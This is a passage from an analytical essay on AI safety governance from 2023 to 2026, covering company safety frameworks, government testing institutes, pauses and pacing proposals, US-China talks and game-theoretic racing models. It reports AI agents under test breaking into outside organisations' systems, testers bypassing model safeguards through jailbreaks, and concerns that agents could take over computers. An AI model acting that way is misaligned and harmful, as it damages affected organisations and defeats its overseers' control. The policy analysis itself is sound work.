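| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Companies | Partly kept. 12 of 20 had published one by December 2025, some of them late |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Companies | Partly kept. METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, but every company scored below 25% with Stelling and colleagues for defining how much risk it would accept |
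| Do not develop or deploy a model above the threshold | Companies | Partly kept on paper. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight |
| Make someone responsible and be open about it | Companies | Mostly weak. The median score for governance was 20% |
| Build a network of institutes | Ten countries and the EU | Kept |
| Prepare proposals for risk thresholds before Paris | 27 countries and the EU | No agreed thresholds at Paris |
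| Support a full scientific report before Paris | 27 countries and the EU | Kept in January 2025 |

The Midas Project, a campaign group, checked the companies close to the deadline. Most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise, according to the group's press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

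The companies did somewhat better on their 2023 promises to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies' publicly disclosed behaviour in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found an average of 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, though this may partly reflect undisclosed measures, since companies have a reason to keep their security secret.

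Some frameworks did change how companies acted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against theft of the model and its use in developing biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold in its framework that required them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. Both companies added safeguards and released their products on schedule, which cost much less than cancelling them would have.

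The frameworks also became weaker. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to outside tests of its safeguards. The final version, published in August, had neither, and by then Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind dropped some of its numerical thresholds and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from the published versions whether the companies had learned from experience or were backing away from their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained at length why, but its new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for a company whose competitors carried on.

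If companies measure risk against their competitors and one lowers its standard, the others can lower theirs without appearing to add much risk. The whole industry may then end up less careful than any company intended. But the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own safety body, has argued that fixed thresholds put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others ignore them. Both arguments are sound, and they suggest that a company can keep a strict promise more easily when its competitors are bound by the same one. The Seoul summit was supposed to provide that common promise, but governments had no way to enforce it.

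In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published an assessment of nine AI companies. Seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators and concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for strict limits, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so the grades deserve some caution. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalised models that anyone can download and inspect. The finding on pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because readers can compare the companies' old and new policies.

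### What survived in the institutes

The record of the summits supports the view that the safety talks were a brief product of the alarm of 2023, and that politicians lost interest once they were more worried about growth and China. But the record of the British institute supports the view that the alarm left working institutions that only had to change their names.

The British institute has kept a budget of about £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. By December 2025 it had tested over 30 models, up from 16 after its first year. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was becoming harder. Bypassing the safeguards on questions about biological weapons took them about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

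The American centre is much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 budget, about the same as it first received, although the models had become far more capable. Even so, in 2025 it discovered two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. That September it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The report was useful safety research, but Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance.

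Access also improved, though companies still decided how much to give. Belfield expected government testing to begin in earnest with GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2 and Llama 4. Both institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before its release. OpenAI worked with them on GPT-5's safeguards and sometimes gave testers versions without the usual protections. But Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public, TIME reported in August 2025. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

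International cooperation narrowed to technical work. In February 2026 the United States declined to back the second edition of Bengio's report, although it had supported the first. It remained in the network of institutes, which by then had run three joint tests, including one of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In December 2025 the members had renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", with Britain as coordinator.

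## Developers ask for limits while the US government resists them, 2026

On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit's declaration came out, Anthropic put into effect the policy dropping its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for common limits on AI development, while President Trump opposed rules that might hold the industry back.

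### Restraint tied to rivals

The argument for Anthropic's change is that stopping alone may achieve little. A developer with a six-month lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, but one level with a less careful rival may only give that rival the lead by stopping. But if the leading developers are all level, none of them has to stop, and developers are most tempted to skip a check when competition is close.

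Anthropic acted more cautiously that spring than its new promise suggested. Amodei later wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Outsiders can't count on such restraint again without a promise.

In June, Anthropic asked the US government to impose limits that the company would no longer accept alone. It had mostly supported transparency laws until then, but now it wanted independent experts to test the most capable models, and an agency with the power to block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to aircraft inspections and cited Mythos's effect on cybersecurity as a reason for the change. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*,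 the rules would cover only developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

### The first pauses

In July the public learned that AI agents OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a much broader pause in the training, evaluation and use of its most capable models.

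These interruptions followed failures of the companies' own controls, whereas researchers had requested a six-month pause in 2023 before anything had gone badly wrong.

OpenAI has probably resumed most of the work it paused in September. In November it described the pause in the past tense, without giving an end date, and its newest public model by then was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The release is limited evidence that work resumed, because OpenAI may have done much of the training before the pause.

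### Pacing instead of pausing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei acknowledged that "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal", but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over computers across the internet.

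Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading developer would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei combined this last step with restrictions on advanced chips for China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. NSCAI had similarly paired rivalry with safety diplomacy in 2021.

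Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), but he made no commitment for his company. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for pacing, which its supporters distinguished from a pause. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On this view, people who sign such a letter may want AI to advance as fast as the letter's opponents do, and object only to a sudden acceleration beyond that.

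Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that developers could not have used the time well, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point about research is fair, but governments could have used the time. In March 2023 no country had a public body that tested frontier models, and Britain's was still building its tests a year later.

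### Anthropic's delay and proposed speed limit

On 30 November 2026, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Amodei published a sequel. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the text-prediction stage) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had caused the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). It did not make the delay conditional on competitors doing the same, so it went further than the February policy would suggest.

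Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, the company would not use it to make future models more capable, though safety and security research could go ahead. Amodei wanted Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, so that people would have time to study each model before it was used to build the next.

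The waiting period was one of five principles that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed for legislation. The others were:

- compulsory risk assessments, including before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally
- outside tests and audits, with a government power to block dangerous models
- independent evaluators inside companies
- safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a power to stop training or release if a company falls short of them.

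He continued to call a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

On the anniversary, Altman called the original ChatGPT a "bumbling preview", according to the Free Press Journal. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to people, because people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. They also proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

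OpenAI proposed to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The usual definition is:

perplexity = e raised to the power of −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, the lowest possible score.

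OpenAI's published figures are below 1, so they must be on another scale, possibly a logarithm. 新智元 reported that they fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, then to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The decline in 2026 was larger than the total decline over roughly the previous three years. OpenAI's chart shows only a question mark for the abilities of a model between 0.68 and 0.70. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that he did not know what those abilities would be and that the company might not be testing for them.

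機器之心's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* explains that new models quickly reach the maximum score on many ordinary tests, whereas perplexity keeps falling as pretraining improves, which could make it a steadier measure. But companies would have to measure it on the same text in the same way. Perplexity also misses some abilities that a model gains from later training or from tools, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. Because a low perplexity does not show which dangerous abilities a model has, OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

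The argument for applying the same thresholds to all developers is that no company would then fall behind its competitors by doing a required safety check. If only one of two evenly matched companies does a two-month check, it falls two months behind. OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

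This protection would be incomplete because the leading company would reach each threshold first and have to stop while its competitors kept training. The standard would also have to cover Chinese developers, or American ones would still fear losing ground to them. 機器之心 notes that OpenAI has not specified where the thresholds should be, who should set them or who should check compliance.

### The White House accord

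Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On the 29th he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The main difference from the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 is that outsiders would check how a company operates as well as test its models.

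The results were mixed by the end of November. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers, to protect their intellectual property, are not giving evaluators the full access that employees have. In 2023 the British government had accepted access through a chat window instead of model weights for much the same reason.

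After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than the companies and proposed banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. This may improve the chances of a law, though Trump could still veto one.

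### The talks with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

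Before Trump's trip to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. They hoped to prevent misunderstandings and share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Britain had kept testing out of its talks with China at Bletchley.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). The new understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. It is also less certain, because neither government included it in a written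 statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general report from Chinese state media that Xi wanted to keep AI "under human control".

Competition continued alongside the talks. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The United States kept its restrictions on advanced chips, although it licensed some sales to China. An agreement about military decisions limits how governments use AI but does not stop companies from training more capable models.

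### The shocks of 2022 and 2026 compared

| | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Agent break-ins, public from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What people learned | Millions of people wanted a chatbot, even one that made mistakes | Developers could lose control of AI agents during their own tests |
| Who was harmed | Nobody comparably on the day | Organisations whose systems the agents entered, with little economic damage |
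| Who asked for restraint | Outside researchers and campaigners first, then executives who wanted rules but kept training | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What restraint cost | Anthropic held back Claude and took about three years to catch up with OpenAI | At least six weeks of pretraining for Anthropic, and an undisclosed cost for OpenAI |
| How soon governments announced new talks | About six months | About ten weeks |

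The break-ins fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's launch did, because something had gone wrong and there were victims. Google had seen from ChatGPT what it might lose by waiting, but after the break-ins developers could also see what could happen if they went ahead without better controls.

Governments announced talks sooner in 2026 than in 2023, but not necessarily because they took the danger more seriously. A state visit takes months to arrange, so Trump and Xi would probably have met anyway, and the incidents gave them another subject to discuss. In 2023 Britain had to organise a new summit and persuade 27 other countries to sign a declaration. Eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, the United States also had legally binding reporting requirements. Trump revoked them in 2025, and the federal government had not replaced them by the end of November 2026.

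The break-ins did not stop the corporate race either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published his own warning about losing control of AI, though a company loses much less by issuing a warning than by delaying a release.

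### Self-interest and sincerity

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, suspects that the leading developers want rules that suit them. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most small companies, but this only partly answers his objection, because a new competitor would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. OpenAI also proposed a yardstick that it had chosen itself and had used for years to measure its own progress.

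Tech Trenches questions the timing. When Amodei published his first essay, Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus for its share sale. The public version, dated 26 October, listed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining among the risks to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and 11 days later Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct. The company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Outsiders have not seen the original training schedule and can't check when the work resumes.

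The second essay cannot have raised the price of the initial sale, because Anthropic had already sold the shares. The first could have, though warning investors of slower progress and lost revenue in a prospectus is an unusual way to promote shares. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in the prospectus would also carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the second essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

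The details of Anthropic's requests are the best evidence of sincerity. In June, before the public knew about the break-ins, it asked for the government to have the power to block its own models. In November, Amodei opposed a federal law that would broadly prevent states from setting stricter safety rules. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had obeyed the regulations. A company interested only in convenient rules would usually want the opposite on both points. OpenAI published figures on its progress that competitors could use.

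A shared limit would spare a careful company the disadvantage of acting alone, so its managers can sincerely want one and also expect to benefit. According to thezvi, the more serious problem is that Anthropic still helps drive the race while asking others to be careful. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer and country took part. If Amodei said yes, that would suggest he objects to a pause mostly because rivals might not stop. If he said no, he would want to keep building more powerful AI as long as he believed it could be safe, even if a pause could be perfectly enforced.

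## Why firms and governments reacted differently: the explanations tested

At least five things could explain why ChatGPT's launch set companies racing and, some months later, brought governments together to talk about AI safety. Each would have led companies and governments to behave in particular ways.

| Explanation | Companies would | Governments would |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | drop precautions when a rival came close | compete in the same way when a rival state came close |
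| Information | react to news about customers and profits | react to news about what AI could do and how worried voters were |
| Cost | promise a lot and rarely delay a product | sign declarations and pass few laws |
| Opportunity | release sooner if they had a product waiting | act where a proposal and a willing leader were already in place |
| Industry interest | support talks that bound competitors or headed off stricter laws | accept terms that suited the companies |

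### Incentives: the racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a given ability and chooses only its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

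Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by D. Once the leader has chosen s, the other team can do one of two things:

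- let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e)
- overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which is worth almost s − D.

The second team will hold back only if letting the leader win is worth at least as much as overtaking:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

This simplifies to se ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the most the leader can afford is:

s = min(1, D/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. If enmity (e) is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 with the smaller lead, the other team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.5 from overtaking and 0.3 from holding back. Less enmity helps as much as a bigger lead. With e at 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 would allow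 complete safety.

Google's behaviour in 2022 roughly fits the model. Google could hold LaMDA back with little to lose while no competitor was using a chatbot to threaten its search engine. ChatGPT made Google's lead look small or non-existent, and Google responded by speeding up reviews and lowering its standards for releasing some products. It also stood to lose its search business if a competitor won.

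But Google was arguably behind by December 2022, and in this model a team that is behind never releases anything. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers a race between states, in which a laggard holds back a risky technology if the laggard is not very capable or the rivalry is moderate. A capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may gamble on the technology. Before it released Bard, Google had strong models but no chatbot on the market, so it looked more like a capable laggard than a leader.

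The racing model also assumes a single prize, but chatbot developers release new versions every few months, and Google recovered from Bard's poor start. The model leaves out liability and reputation too. Even without causing a disaster, Bard's mistake about a telescope contributed to a sharp fall in Alphabet's shares. Losses like that give a company a reason to be more careful than the model predicts.

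Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race that continues over time. Two firms can speed up, slow down or stop whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady speed. There is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. In the simplest case, where that risk is constant, both firms do better by keeping level with safety research than by racing forever if the yearly risk is at least:

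(1 − g) × p

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and p is the yearly growth in profits when both firms race. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at 40% of top speed, the threshold is 0.6 × 10%, or 6% a year. Below that, both firms would lose money from an agreement even if each was certain to keep it. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms always race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high levels only restraint lasts.

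In December 2022 Google's managers were worried about embarrassing answers, and few would have put the chance of a catastrophe near 6% a year. ChatGPT had also just revealed a growing market, which raises the threshold. The model would therefore predict a race. After the break-ins of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic thought the danger was greater and asked for restraint, which also fits the model. However, both companies kept releasing AI systems, so their view of the risk had changed more than their behaviour.

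### Information: what each side learned

If information mattered most, people who already had it should have acted before the launch. Microsoft, which had seen GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, did act early and was negotiating a larger investment in OpenAI by October. Google knew how chatbots worked but didn't know that millions of people would use one that made mistakes, and it acted within weeks of finding out.

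This explanation fits governments less well. Officials could try ChatGPT themselves and see the public's interest in it, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues later measured. Yet British ministers changed their approach only after researchers and executives warned them about future models, so the information that mattered most to them came from the industry and its critics.

Later events are a better test, because companies and governments each received the kind of news that the other had reacted to earlier. In January 2025 American officials learned from DeepSeek's R1 that a rival was closer than they had thought, much as Google had learned from ChatGPT, and they talked even more about winning. In July 2026 AI companies learned that their own systems could be dangerous, and two of them asked for limits. In both cases, what people had learned affected their response more than the kind of organisation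 they worked for. The American example is weaker, since Trump had made dominance in AI official policy before R1 caused alarm.

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, but more knowledge does not always increase the danger. In their model, each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The last column below gives the chance of disaster for two teams when e and μ are both 0.5.

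| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's ability | 1 − μ/(2e) | 50% |
| only its own ability | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) | 78% |
| both teams' abilities | 1 − μ/(3e) | 67% |

In this example, partial knowledge is the most dangerous because a team with a comfortable lead cannot tell that it has one. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that when abilities are revealed, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close may compete more dangerously.

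OpenAI apparently had this kind of partial knowledge in November 2022, when it had heard a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot but did not know how good the chatbot was or whether Anthropic meant to release it soon.

Fudenberg and Koh make a stronger case for openness. If firms can hide what they have built until release, a firm can gain a large lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 seven months before announcing it. Learning that a rival is close mostly gives a firm a reason to hurry in a single race, but in a continuing race it also helps the firm check whether its rival is still holding back. Government testers could help with this if they saw models early enough and companies trusted them to keep secrets.

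### Cost: talking and holding back

The British institute had £100 million to cover two financial years, or roughly $60 million a year, and the American institute started with about $10 million. Microsoft had told investors that one percentage point of the search-advertising market was worth about $2 billion a year, more than 30 times the British institute's annual funding. By that estimate, Google would have given up about $20 billion a year if it had lost ten points by withholding a chatbot.

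The Bletchley Declaration committed governments to almost nothing. By CSET's test of costly signals, the British institute was a more serious signal than the declaration, which had few definite terms that anyone could break, because the government spent money on the institute upfront.

Companies made promises that required little of them as readily as governments did. Most of their 2023 commitments to the White House applied only to future models, and under their later safety frameworks they usually added safeguards and released the product on schedule. The sacrifice each action required therefore explains why both groups promised a good deal and gave up little.

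Chip controls were expensive, but they may not be an exception, because companies such as Nvidia paid most of the cost. Rules for AI developers would also have cost companies more than the government, so it is less obvious why Britain avoided them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment, especially from the United States. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it did not fully commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies that were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation.

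Holding back alone may also achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI laboratories, from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the same limit on the share of computing power devoted to making AI more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one follows the limit, the others slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

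Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates of the real risk. The paper is also weak evidence that commercial rivalry causes racing, because Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into this research. The other motives in the model supply only about a tenth of the pressure needed for that, and Gan set the strength of the rivalry to supply the rest. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule depends less on that choice.

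### Opportunity: why Britain was ready

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published an influential account of how governments come to act on an issue. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his three "streams", which mostly run separately. The first is the problems that officials think need attention, the second is policy proposals, which specialists may have worked on for years, and the third is politics, including elections, the public mood and who is in office. Occasionally, often after a crisis or a change of government, someone has a chance to bring all three together, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window soon closes, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. The people who use it may be lobbyists or less visible figures such as analysts and academics, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

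In 2018, a House of Lords committee recommended a global AI summit, but most politicians saw no urgent problem for it to solve, and the British government let the idea drop. By May 2023, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and experts' warnings had given them an urgent problem to address, and the government then took up the proposal. It also had a new taskforce with £100 million that it could turn towards testing.

The politics were favourable too. Ritchie and colleagues describe Sunak as a prime minister with extensive Silicon Valley connections who wanted technology to revive a weak economy, which made a summit more attractive than new rules. Two technology investors, Hogarth and Clifford, then did much of the work of turning the idea into policy. There is no sign that Sunak got the idea from the Lords report, so the proposal may have been available mainly in the sense that governments are used to holding summits.

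Other governments also relied on laws or drafts they already had. The EU had a draft law, so its negotiators added duties for general-purpose models. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. Congress heard many proposals but never agreed on one. The other explanations account for these differences much less well.

Britain's opportunity to legislate on AI ended before it passed a law. In February 2024 the government accepted that "all jurisdictions will, in time, want to place targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable systems, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, but it did not propose any, and Sunak lost office five months later.

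Kingdon's account is easier to apply afterwards than to use for prediction, because almost any successful policy had a problem, a proposal and some political support. The comparison between 2018 and 2023 is useful because the proposal stayed much the same while the other conditions changed. But it does not explain why warnings about catastrophe persuaded Sunak more than warnings about bias or lost jobs. Kingdon's account also partly fits Google, which had already built a chatbot when ChatGPT gave its managers a reason to release one.

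### Industry interest: what the companies wanted

A company will ask for binding rules if it wants to restrain its competitors, and offer voluntary promises if it wants to avoid rules. OpenAI did some of both. Altman proposed licences to the US Senate and, eight days later, threatened to leave Europe over a law that was already being drafted.

By 2025 the companies were arguing harder against rules. In its advice on Trump's AI action plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted by Abiri. Google told the government that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. That May, the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the moratorium did not become law. Abiri thinks such arguments persist because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

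It is harder to believe that the companies encouraged the Bletchley summit to head off a British law, because Britain was not preparing one, though they might still have hoped to influence Washington and Brussels. Industry interest explains the testing arrangement, which left the companies in control, better than it explains the summit.

Fudenberg and Koh note critics' concern that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Such protection is hard to distinguish from a genuine safety policy. Armstrong and colleagues find that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous, and Gan finds that each laboratory races harder when it has more rivals. A rule that kept out new companies could therefore both reduce the danger and enrich the existing ones.

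A company's position on rules that would burden it is more revealing. Anthropic supported such rules in June 2026. Companies gave up less in the White House accord that September, because it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord therefore does not slow the race, and even if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

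### Were companies and governments really so different?

Companies and governments both competed and both showed restraint, sometimes giving up a great deal to do so. Describing companies as racing and governments as talking therefore leaves out much of the record.

| | Competition | Restraint or cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, at little cost | Nadella's remark about making Google dance | the extinction statement and most of the White House commitments |
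| Companies, at higher cost | spending on data centres | OpenAI's six months of testing GPT-4, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in 2026 |
| Governments, at little cost | speeches about AI superpowers | the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations |
| Governments, at higher cost | American chip controls | the EU's duties for developers, and the British institute |

Dividing acts by how much firms and governments had to give up fits these events better. Both showed restraint most often when they had to give up little, and both spent far more on competing than on safety. In the spring of 2023, the British government promised about nine times as much for computing as for its taskforce. But this division cannot explain why governments agreed to test models with some countries and only to sign statements with others.

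The difference between allies and rivals is more useful here. Britain invited China to sign a declaration but arranged testing only with "like-minded" governments. In the racing model, allies have low enmity (e), so they can be careful even when they are nearly level. Companies behaved similarly when they had a stake in each other's success. OpenAI gave Microsoft early access to GPT-4, and Google invested in Anthropic. There are exceptions, such as France's wish to protect Mistral from American companies and the understanding on military AI that the United States and China reached in Shenzhen.

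Rival states may have selfish reasons to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or observe a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The paper gives a state that races a safety level of 0.85. If we read that as the chance of avoiding disaster, even a certain win by racing is worth only 0.85. If two evenly matched states both stop, each can expect 1 − W/2, which is better if W is below 0.3. The argument for a moratorium therefore depends largely on how much worse it is to come second. American officials who described AI as a contest the country had to win were in effect claiming that W was large.

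Most governments at Bletchley also had almost nothing to lose by supporting caution, because their countries had no companies able to train models on the largest scale. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that all such companies were in the United States, London or China, and he distinguished between "AI takers and AI makers". The United States and China had far more to lose, and they combined talks with the most serious competition.

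Unlike a company, a government can require every developer in its territory to follow the same rule, and it can negotiate openly with other governments. Google and Microsoft could not simply have agreed to delay their chatbots, because such an agreement between competitors might have broken competition law. Companies that wanted a common limit therefore had to ask governments for one. This fits the incentives explanation, since an executive who expects everyone to race has a good reason to ask for a rule.

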